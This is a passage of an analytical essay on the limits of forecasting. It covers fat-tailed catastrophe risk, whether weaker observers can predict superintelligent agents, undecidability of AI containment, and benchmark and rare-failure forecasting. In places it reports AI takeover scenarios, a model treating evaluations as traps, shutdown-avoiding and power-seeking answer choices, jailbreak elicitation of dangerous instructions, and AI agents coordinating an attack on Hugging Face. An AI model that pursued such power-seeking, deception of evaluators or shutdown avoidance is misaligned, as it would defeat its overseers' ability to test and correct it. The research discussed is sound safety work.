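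Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, set out the mathematics. Let P(K) be the probability that an event kills more than K people, and G(K) the expected number of deaths, counting only events above that size. Then

G(K) = K·P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with x running from K upwards

The first term is the probability times the threshold. The integral adds the deaths beyond the threshold, and it can be much larger. Suppose that the chance of more than x deaths falls as x^(−α), a so-called power law. Small values of α mean "fat tails", in which enormous events are not so rare. In an invented example with a 1% chance of more than 1,000 deaths, the first term is always 10 deaths, but the total varies widely:

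| α | Expected deaths from events above 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 110 |
| 0.5, with no limit on deaths | Infinite |
| 0.5, with a limit of 8 billion deaths | About 57,000 |

Taleb and colleagues say that α is well below 1 for pandemics and wars. The world's population is finite, so the expectation can't literally be infinite, but even with that limit it depends mostly on the largest events. Small errors in the probability also matter more, since halving the probability when α is 0.5 quadruples the corresponding event size.

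Tetlock, Lu and Mellers had already answered the charge of a masquerade in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), saying that they never claimed to measure extreme risks. The tournaments aimed to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that events would soon settle, such as whether the Assad regime would fall in 2013. Experts chose questions about events they thought were between 10% and 90% likely. On more than 400 of these questions over four years, the project's average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, including a prediction market for analysts with access to classified information.

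This is strong evidence of skill on questions of that type but very weak evidence of skill on rare events, partly because of the scoring. The tournaments used the Brier score, the same squared penalty as in the concert forecast example. If an event's true chance is 1%, forecasting 0.01% adds only about 0.0001 to the average penalty compared with forecasting 1%. Forecasting 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody had tested superforecasters on extreme risks, and that the benefits of their methods should shrink towards zero as events get rarer. They suggest a logarithmic score for rare events, because its penalty is heavy when someone gives a tiny probability to something that then happens.

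They also use hypothetical curves, based on earlier tournament results, to show how much greater accuracy helps. To catch half of the events that happen, ordinary forecasters would raise a false alarm for 31% of those that don't, and superforecasters for 16%. That is a considerable improvement when the events are common. But for an event with a chance of one in 1,000, superforecasters would still raise about 320 false alarms for every correct one.

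Tetlock and colleagues' best argument is that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If a frightening story were enough to justify precautions, anyone could block genetically modified crops or a particle collider by making up such a story. Taleb and his co-authors had tried to avoid this by limiting precautions to systemic risks with fat tails. Tetlock and colleagues answer that someone still has to decide which stories are too implausible to act on, and that this is a judgment of probability. They ask what a prudent American president would have done in late 2019 if briefings had raised his estimate of the probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

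Tetlock and colleagues call the two approaches complementary. Taleb and colleagues reject this and say that the joint 2013 paper meant the opposite. A change can make large events rarer but much worse, so P(K) falls while G(K) rises, and skill at estimating one does not imply skill at estimating the other. They also doubt that any commander would benefit from learning that the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea was 17% instead of 15%.

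Taleb is right that a tournament record doesn't show that someone can estimate the expected harm from a pandemic. But the formula for G(K) contains P(K), so his own mathematics doesn't make probabilities useless. Raising P(K) from 1% to 10% multiplies the expected harm by ten if the shape of the tail stays the same. Forecasters also need to estimate that shape, which they don't do in tournaments of yes-or-no questions.

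Both sides argue mainly about wars and pandemics, which people have described for centuries. A tournament could also score forecasts of "something not on this list", as long as the organizers fixed the list beforehand and could tell afterwards whether the outcome was on it. The size of the harm is harder to forecast, because there are no past sizes from which to estimate α for a kind of event that nobody has seen. The hospital's 12% covers both a new type of clerical error and a new infection that closes the building, and we can't tell from the count of old reports how much of the 12% belongs to each.

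## Can a less capable observer predict a more capable agent?

Some writers on AI think that an agent can be hard to predict simply because it is more capable than the observer, unlike ponds, storms and bacteria, which are hard to predict for other reasons. The idea goes back to the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it and told him that nobody else could write it either. Vinge came to think that writers face this problem whenever they imagine minds greater than their own.

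### Predicting the move and predicting the winner

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the puzzle with chess. A weak player trying to guess Garry Kasparov's next move can only choose the best move she can find, and she would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. It is therefore unclear what her belief that Kasparov is the stronger player leads her to expect.

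A less capable observer can expect a more capable agent to win without knowing what moves it will make. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted its moves in their heads. But they knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game better than the moves that led to it.

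The article then describes RandomBlue, a player that chooses its moves by lottery, using the probabilities the observer assigns to Deep Blue's moves. If she gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance, RandomBlue plays each of them 5% of the time. She therefore makes the same move predictions for both players, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she suspects that it found something she missed, but she assumes that such a move by RandomBlue is a random blunder. Her probabilities for every move in every position imply a single probability of winning, which should be the same against both. She can expect different results only because she can't carry out that calculation.

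Her confidence about the result therefore comes from knowing that Deep Blue is good at chess and what it is trying to do, not from her forecasts of its moves. If a programmer had accidentally reversed the sign in its scoring rule, Deep Blue would have used its skill to lose, and a forecaster who didn't know about the mistake would have confidently predicted the wrong result.

The gap in ability also matters only in some settings. At tic-tac-toe, where most people know how to force a draw, even a perfect player has no strategy that would surprise them. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

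The argument about Deep Blue also holds only if the observer has no computer. Someone with an exact copy of the program and a faster machine could compute each move before Deep Blue made it. She could then play as well as Deep Blue without becoming any cleverer. Deep Blue's moves are therefore not structurally unpredictable to an observer who can run any algorithm. An agent on the live internet is harder to predict this way, because its next action may depend on a message that nobody has written yet.

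### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy formalizes Vinge's idea in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals, and offers a four-step proof.

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. She could then make the same decisions herself.
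3. That would make her as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so she can't predict its decisions.

The second step doesn't cover an observer with a copy of the program, who makes the same decisions only while the copy is running. The third step works only if the observer predicts all of the system's decisions, since matching some of them wouldn't make her as smart. The proof therefore shows at most that an unaided person will get some decision wrong. It doesn't show how many or which ones. It is consistent with a person predicting 999 decisions out of 1,000, including every dangerous one.

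Yampolskiy concedes that people can make statistical predictions about a superintelligence that are better than chance. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thinks the laws of physics would still let us exclude some possibilities. Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" permanently impossible, although we can make AI safer.

This conclusion follows only if we also assume that we can't know what all of a system's actions have in common without predicting each one. That assumption is false for a chess program whose interface accepts only legal moves, because we can be sure its next move will be legal even though we can't predict which move it will make.

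Yampolskiy's better argument is that any goal can be reached by countless routes, most of which have harmful side effects. A passenger may be certain that her driver will reach the airport on time without knowing whether he will run red lights. Similarly, an observer who can predict that a capable system will achieve its goal may still be unable to predict what it will damage on the way. A forecaster can ask separately about only the kinds of damage she has thought of.

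*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes that forecasters predict "validity indicators", measurable results such as success or safety, instead of everything a system does. Predicting whether a self-driving car will arrive safely is a different task from driving it. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's results depend mainly on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a simple formula can predict where each will do well. A passenger who can't drive could use such a formula to decide when to stay at home. Two other systems follow no simple pattern. The example shows that a forecast can be much simpler than the system it is about, but because the systems are hypothetical, it doesn't show that real ones fail in such orderly ways.

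### What the theorems prove

Other arguments rely on the halting problem, so they apply even to observers with unlimited computing power. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a checker that reports whether running a given program would harm people. Like the detector for programs that print "Hello", a perfect checker would solve the halting problem, because a programmer can make a harmful act depend on whether some other computation stops.

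To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system must be able to run any program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem, but grant that a checker might still have an arbitrarily small error rate.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers don't need to check arbitrary programs. It gave the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, whose behavior anyone can predict. CSER added that designers could build an AI system that never runs arbitrary subprograms, but conceded that complex systems may still be unpredictable in practice.

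CSER is right about the theorem, but a question can be undecidable even for one particular system. For example, no algorithm can predict the path of Moore's particle from every starting point. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a similar result about agents that consist of a language model and a set of tools. For some fixed agents, no algorithm can decide for every prompt whether the agent will run a dangerous program. This is because the tools may run for an unlimited time. Allowing only approved tools doesn't help if one of them is an interpreter, because the agent can pass it a dangerous program as data. If designers limit the agent's memory, the numbers it can handle and its running time, the question becomes decidable, but no known method is fast in every case.

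*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can verify the alignment of every AI system that can run any program. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes Alfonseca and colleagues' use of the same theorem. He finds that the theorem can't settle in general whether machine traits such as being moral or contained are decidable.

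In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) shows how much depends on the rule someone wants to enforce. A gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. He may study the code for as long as he likes but accepts only evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

| Rule | Can he eventually confirm every violation? | Can he eventually confirm every case of compliance? |
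|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever secret memo you receive | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but for some programs this takes about T steps |

Pérez-Acle describes a program, similar to Moore's Fermat program, that opens the safe if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, which says no such number exists, so the gatekeeper can't certify the program, though he can refuse to run it.

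### Systems designed for checking

The gatekeeper can block every program that doesn't come with a proof that it is permitted. Pérez-Acle proves that any rulebook that never approves a forbidden program also fails to approve some permitted program about as long as the rulebook itself. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that hard cases were "adversarial rather than typical". This suggests that code is rarely hard to check by accident, but it is less reassuring about code that a capable system writes to get past the gatekeeper. Requiring proofs protects against both, because an invalid proof fails the check no matter who wrote it.

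Designers can also build the guarantee into the system. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that although no general method can verify every AI model, engineers can assemble endlessly many verified models from verified parts. They can also add a filter that replaces an output with a safe default unless a judging program approves it. The filter works for any model that always stops. Running the model in a loop, as agents do, can break the guarantee, so the paper proposes forcing the loop to end after a fixed number of steps.

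*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) suggests attaching a separate proof to each output. Finding such a proof might take superhuman ability, but checking it is routine. A weaker observer could then be certain that an answer has the required property, even though she could never have predicted the answer.

All these methods need a precise statement of what counts as safe. Melo and colleagues say that writing the judging program is the main practical difficulty. A proof might establish that a self-driving car always keeps its stopping distance in a mathematical model of the road. But the harm an email does depends on what its readers do next, which no proof about the text alone can establish. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable models of how AI systems affect their surroundings as a research aim, and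 says that some of the approaches "remain challenging to construct".

Alfonseca and colleagues think that checkable systems are too limited to matter, because problems such as epidemics and climate change need systems with access to the whole state of the world. Their theorem doesn't prove this. A general system might, for example, design a vaccine and leave the dosing pump to a small program that engineers have verified. How much useful work people can divide this way is an engineering question.

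### Limits on the AI system's own forecasts

A superintelligent forecaster would face many of the same obstacles people do. Fox argues that no machine, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or compute what no Turing machine can. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that an agent designing a smarter successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

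A weaker observer sometimes has an advantage. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) considers an AI system that says whether a program always stops, and may answer "don't know". Suppose the system always replies and never makes a mistake. It then has to answer "don't know" about a version of Turing's program D that loops only when told that it stops, so the program stops. A person who trusts the system can work out that the program stops, but if the system gave that answer, the program would loop and the answer would be false. Like Wolpert's questions about a forecaster's own conclusions, this example is contrived, and it gives people no advantage in predicting markets or wars.

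Chaos is a more practical limit. The research group AI Impacts calculated that the uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of about 240 million (5¹²) and is as large as the disks. No intelligence could measure the ball precisely enough to predict many more bounces.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) considers stories in which an AI system takes over the world through a long and delicate plan. In one story, the system says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, which starts a chain of events that ends with deadly nanofactories. AI Impacts argues that somewhere along the chain, a chaotic process would make the next step unpredictable. It also doubts that an AI system could manipulate someone by simulating her brain and testing messages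 on the simulation. Chaos among neurons typically makes small differences grow within a second, so the simulation would soon stop matching the person.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports that Anderson and Lawrence cite limits on predictability as limits on intelligence itself. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps most with short-term goals. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. From this they infer that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts finds this unlikely because people are bad at many tasks that are not inherently unpredictable. It says chaos may make the difference in skill smaller than expected, but not close to zero.

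The pinball figures support that reply. A player who judges the ball's position by eye to within a millimetre can foresee about two bounces before her error reaches the size of a disk. With the best possible instrument, she could foresee about 12, which is still a low limit but six times as many. Small advantages also add up. Someone with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent, even-money bets has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead, although she can hardly predict any single bet.

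A more capable system could also avoid the need for long forecasts by watching what happens and correcting course, as people do when they plan successfully in a chaotic world. AI Impacts itself notes that a pinball player can aim away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Persuasion doesn't require simulating a brain either, since a system could send thousands of people different messages and keep the ones that work. Chaos is therefore a good objection to plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions, but not to the general claim that an AI system could outsmart people. It also doesn't make the system safer to trust, because a system can't guarantee that its actions will be harmless if it can't foresee their effects.

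### Cases that would settle the dispute

Both sides can accept the theorems, so the deciding cases would have to involve actual systems. A sceptic like Yampolskiy should moderate his position if a system clearly surpassed people in an open environment, its less capable overseers had named the properties that mattered beforehand, and their forecasts held up while others tried hard to make them fail. To refute his claim about complete safety, the overseers would also need a proof based on an accurate model of the environment, because no number of successful trials rules out failure in the next one.

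CSER's position would be hard to defend if someone showed that every system able to do some important job must run arbitrary programs without a time limit, or that requiring proofs always prevents the work people want done. The failure of one supposedly verified system wouldn't be enough, because it would show that its designers had made a mistake, perhaps in their model of the world, and another design might still succeed.

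The dispute about chaos needs a different test, in which researchers give increasingly capable systems the same data and measure how well they do on tasks that depend on foresight, such as trading or persuasion. If performance levelled off near that of the best people, the limit on prediction would probably be close to human ability. Continued improvement would mean that chaos still allows much better prediction than people can manage. AI Impacts suggested studying the most effective brainwashing that people have achieved, but had not yet done so in 2023. Such a study would measure how well humans can manipulate one another, but a more capable system might do better.

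## Which aspects of AI progress and behaviour have been forecast

Developers of large language models have made some remarkably accurate forecasts. The best of them concern training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of C, the computing power that goes into training:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

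Ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and the pattern held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

However, most people want to know whether a model can add, write code or help someone make a weapon, not what its loss is.

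### Sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks, including three-digit addition, on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues called these abilities emergent, and said that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a model independently gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, a scorer who accepts only perfect answers will record a success rate of p⁵.

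| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

As models grow, the values in the left column could rise steadily while those in the right column stay near zero and then jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks occurred under just two scoring rules. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them with a strict enough rule.

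Later work supports parts of both positions. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even under gentler scoring. That same year, Meta forecast how its largest Llama 3 model would score on a set of science questions. It extrapolated the probability the model would give to the correct answers, then converted that into a score. The forecast was only slightly too low. Some abilities that seem to appear suddenly can therefore be forecast with the right intermediate measurement. The jump still matters to users, because an accountant has little use for a total with only four of its five digits correct.

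### A steady index

A scaling law describes how a model's performance changes when developers use the same training method on a larger scale. From late 2024, developers changed the method by training models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts, rose from about 5% to about 25% during 2025. It says that this and similar gains came largely without larger training runs, so a forecaster who knew how much computing power each company would use could still have missed much of the improvement.

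The research organization Epoch AI tracks AI progress with an index that combines more than three dozen benchmarks, or standard tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The top score has risen at a nearly constant 14 points a year since September 2024.

An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, based on releases up to December 2025, put the pace of improvement since April 2024 at about 15 points a year. Extending that trend from the top score in December 2025, 155.1, gives about 162.5 for early June 2026, which matches the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released that month. The trend was less accurate for November 2026, when it gives about 169. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports an index score of 173.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 that month, three or four months earlier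 than the trend implied. One model isn't enough to establish a faster pace, however, since the estimates for recent models are uncertain by about three points either way.

Extending the trend from before April 2024, about 8 points a year, would have given a forecast of only about 145 for June 2026. That is too low by more than a year of progress at the new, faster rate. The trend is linear only when measured from after the change in rate. Nobody could have made this forecast in these units at the time, because Epoch AI introduced the index only in October 2025.

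Part of the smoothness comes from averaging, which also makes the pressure of a gas steadier than the molecular collisions that produce it. If scores on 36 benchmarks varied independently, the noise in their average would be a sixth of the noise in a single score. The real reduction is smaller because one new training method can raise many scores at once.

### An unsteady benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goal of a simple game without instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games, and every model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness (the software through which a model plays). Fable 5.2 has since reached 79% with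 the same harness.

| Model | Epoch AI's index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 0.37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 173.4 | 79% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out in the same month and were half a point apart on Epoch AI's index, but one scored almost four times as high as the other in the games. The index would have been little help in predicting that difference, though Epoch AI says it predicts benchmark performance well, and that may be true of most benchmarks.

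The scoring rule explains some of the jump. A model's score on each level is

(human actions / model's actions)²

so a model that needs ten times as many actions as a person earns 1%, and one that needs twice as many earns 25%. Halving the number of actions quadruples the score. But the organizers also planned to cut a model off at five times the human count, which means that any level it finished would earn at least 4%. With that cutoff, a total of 0.37% means that the model finished less than a tenth of the levels, allowing for their different weights. A total of 62.7% means that it finished at least 62.7% of them. Simply counting finished levels would have shown a jump too.

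The score also depends on the setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model got 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% in OpenAI's own run, which kept the reasoning and summarized older material. A forecast of GPT-5.6 Sol's score can therefore be checked only if it specifies such settings.

Developers can also target a benchmark once it is public. Anthropic built Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became known, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its result with one on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. On Witness, Opus 5 only tied with two other models, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This pattern is consistent with training on similar games but doesn't prove that it happened,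 and ARC Prize attributes the gain on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning. If developers did choose to train for the test, forecasters could not have predicted that decision from past scores.

Forecasters have often greatly underestimated AI performance on particular benchmarks. In a 2021 tournament commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, forecasters expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be about 13% by mid-2022, but it was 50%. They overestimated progress, however, in making image classifiers resist deliberately distorted pictures. More recently, the median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expected a best score of 14% on a hard coding benchmark, and the best model reached 33%.

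Crude extrapolation sometimes does better. In July 2026, when the record on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a post by the blogger Alberto, extended the line on the chart half in jest and concluded that models would master the test by the end of the year. By November the best scores were 79% in the Standard harness and almost 99% in a harness that used a company's own settings. The forecast was nearly right, but Alberto could make it this way only because scores had started to rise, which they had not yet done in March.

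High benchmark scores are also a poor guide to usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of its index. Models that lead on the index don't lead on every benchmark, either. thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 scored 85.6% on ProgramBench, a programming test, while the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%.

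### Ten thousand clean trials

Forecasting how a finished system will behave looks easier, because its developer can run it as often as she likes. Suppose that she tries it 10,000 times and it never does anything harmful. If the chance of harm in each use is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record over n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would have had only a 5% chance:

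(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 trials the bound is about 3 in 10,000, which allows 300 failures over a million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, she would need three million clean trials.

Even this holds only if the trials are independent, and they aren't if she wrote 100 prompts and ran each 100 times. For a fault that only certain prompts trigger, she has only 100 trials, and the bound is 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses.

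The uses also have to resemble the tests, which is becoming harder to arrange because models increasingly recognize tests. thezvi quotes a report from Andon Labs on Vending-Bench, its simulated vending-machine business. In its reasoning, Fable 5.2 treated supplier collapses and customer complaints as traps set by the testers, and it took far less financial risk than other models. Its caution in the simulation is therefore weak evidence that it would be as cautious in a real shop.

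### Extrapolating from near misses

The bound counts every trial without a failure equally, but some may have come much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these near misses to predict failures that testers have not yet seen.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the share of harmful answers the query's elicitation probability. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest values, so they ask how the highest value grows as the number of queries increases. In the upper tail, they find, the logarithm of the elicitation probability tends to follow a power law in the number of queries. An invented example in which each tenfold increase halves the exponent shows what this means:

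| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻², or 1% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹, or 10% |
| 100,000 | 10^(−0.5), or 32% |

A developer who asked 100 queries once each would almost certainly see no harm. If she instead measured each query's probability of eliciting harm and extrapolated, she could predict that some query among 100,000 would elicit it about a third of the time. Jones and colleagues fit the line for this extrapolation to the ten highest values in the test set.

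They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off, though mostly for tiny probabilities. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter because they may lead a developer to release a model she would otherwise have held back.

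Harm can be likely even when no single query is likely to cause it. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

Jones and colleagues also forecast whether standing instructions, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose answers in which it seeks power or avoids shutdown. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 on questions where no instruction in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than not, the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model's choice between two options may not reliably predict its actions.

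These forecasts improve on the three-in-10,000 bound by assuming a shape for the tail, and ten data points provide only a weak check on that assumption. The method also requires that real queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the model. Their largest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries, while popular models answer billions of queries a day. They expect the method to extend to that scale, which is plausible but untested.

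### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A forecaster would also like to know whether a model fails the same way each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

If the right answer to a question is 10, a model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4, a variance of zero and a mean squared error of 16. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is correct on average, so its bias is zero, but its variance and mean squared error are both 16. The paper defines a model's error-incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance, which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

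*The Hot Mess of AI* takes its name from a hypothesis Jascha Sohl-Dickstein put forward in 2023, that as entities become more intelligent, their behavior tends to become less coherent and harder to describe by a single goal. The paper compares inconsistent failures to industrial accidents and treats consistent ones as misalignment, the steady pursuit of a wrong objective.

The two models would need different forecasts. A forecaster can learn from one trial what the first will do on that question, and every copy of it will make the same mistake at once. Repeated trials of the second reveal the odds of each answer but not the next answer, and over a million uses its independent errors will be close to half 6s and half 14s. If Sohl-Dickstein is right, forecasters of more capable systems will have to rely more on odds. The individual errors still wouldn't be structurally unpredictable, because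 the random choices normally come from a deterministic number generator, and someone with a copy of the model, the generator's starting value and identical hardware could reproduce them.

### Forecasting where a system will fail

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, whose six imaginary self-driving systems came up earlier, proposes a research programme on such forecasts, from those about a single user's query to those about the direction of the whole field. It argues that developers should put predictability before performance. It also argues that fully verifying general-purpose systems is no longer feasible and that average accuracy isn't detailed enough, so users need a separate predictor that estimates, before the system runs, whether it will succeed on a particular task.

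Suppose, with invented figures, that a system gets 800 of 1,000 requests right. A predictor flags 300 requests as risky, including 180 of the 200 failures. If people handle the flagged requests themselves, the system's failure rate falls from 20% to about 3% (20 of the remaining 700). The drawback is that people also handle 120 requests that the system would have got right. One of the paper's examples is a team that uses language models to clean data and rejects any output that its predictor flags as likely to be wrong.

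This is a sensible aim, and it avoids Yampolskiy's demand that an observer foresee every decision. But such a predictor learns from earlier successes and failures, so it depends on new requests resembling old ones just as much as a count of clean trials does. It may be least reliable on unusual requests, which are the ones people would most like to be warned about.

### Missing data and missing ideas

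Most of these failures have ordinary causes. Finer-grained scores would have revealed many emergent abilities in advance. In mid-2024 some people at OpenAI knew that reasoning models were coming, so part of the bend in Epoch AI's line was unexpected only to outsiders. A developer who worries about rare failures on familiar queries can test more of those queries, though this costs money.

If Popper and MacIntyre are right, nobody could have fully described the method behind reasoning models without already having thought of it, and no record of past benchmark scores contained it. A forecaster could still have given odds that some new method would speed up progress. The structural limit applies to the content of the idea, and the poor forecasts of particular scores aren't evidence that it applies more widely.

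Attackers raise a separate problem because they can learn which queries a developer has flagged and look for others. More records of old attacks won't solve this.

Jones and colleagues' method also can't measure the elicitation probability of a behavior that nobody has thought to look for, because a tester has to mark each output as showing the behavior or not. She can read outputs for anything odd and estimate how often new kinds of behavior appear, but that estimate applies only to the settings where she collected the outputs, and an agent on the live internet constantly leaves those settings.

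## Were the AI agent incidents of 2026 unforeseeable in principle?

Kauffman thinks evolution is "unprestatable", meaning that nobody can list its possibilities in advance, but he does not extend this claim to current AI. In *Artificial intelligence: unpredictable or unprestatable?*, published on July 8, 2026, Roli, Succi and Kauffman conclude that AI systems are "to some extent, unpredictable but not unprestatable". That evening, an AI agent OpenAI was testing posted the first message on a board that hundreds of other agents later used to plan an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

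### Why Kauffman exempts AI

Roli and colleagues accept that a language model's output can surprise people and that there are theoretical and practical limits to predicting it. They reserve "unprestatable" for processes whose space of possibilities itself changes unpredictably, such as evolution and some human art. In their view, a language model's text comes from a space of possibilities that was already fixed.

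In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) start from Kauffman's claim that no algorithm can deal with an object's uses, because nobody can list them in advance. They infer that only organisms can exploit new uses and that current methods can't produce true artificial general intelligence. Kauffman and Roli reach the same conclusion in *A third transition in science?*, although they don't expect anyone to find a formal proof of their central claim. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) add in *Genealogies of organizational closure* that engineers set a language model's objectives and constraints, whereas an organism generates its own.

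The step from "no list" to "no algorithm" is weak. A program doesn't need a list of uses to find a new one. It can try actions, keep those that help, and build on them, much as selection produces new protein functions. Whether this works depends on how varied the program's actions are and how its surroundings respond, and experimenters can test both.

In *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, Marín (2025) applies Kauffman's idea of the adjacent possible to language models, and so in effect disagrees with Kauffman's exemption. Each word a model writes changes the odds of every later word, so a story that opens on a submarine is unlikely to continue with a horse race. Marín claims to prove that language models are therefore non-ergodic, like the universe, which will never make most possible proteins.

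But a model receives its earlier words as input at every step, up to some maximum length. If we count all of that text as the model's present state, the odds of the next word depend only on the present state. And, like the proteins, texts that a model will never write are still easy to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are

100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000

possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and that one line specifies them all.

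*Indeterminism in Large Language Models* proposes hardware noise as a possible basis for "genuinely novel behavior", because tiny numerical differences between runs can grow inside the network until they change its output. But the noise only affects which of the 10^5,000 possible texts appears, without adding any new ones. Roli and colleagues are therefore right about language models that only write text.

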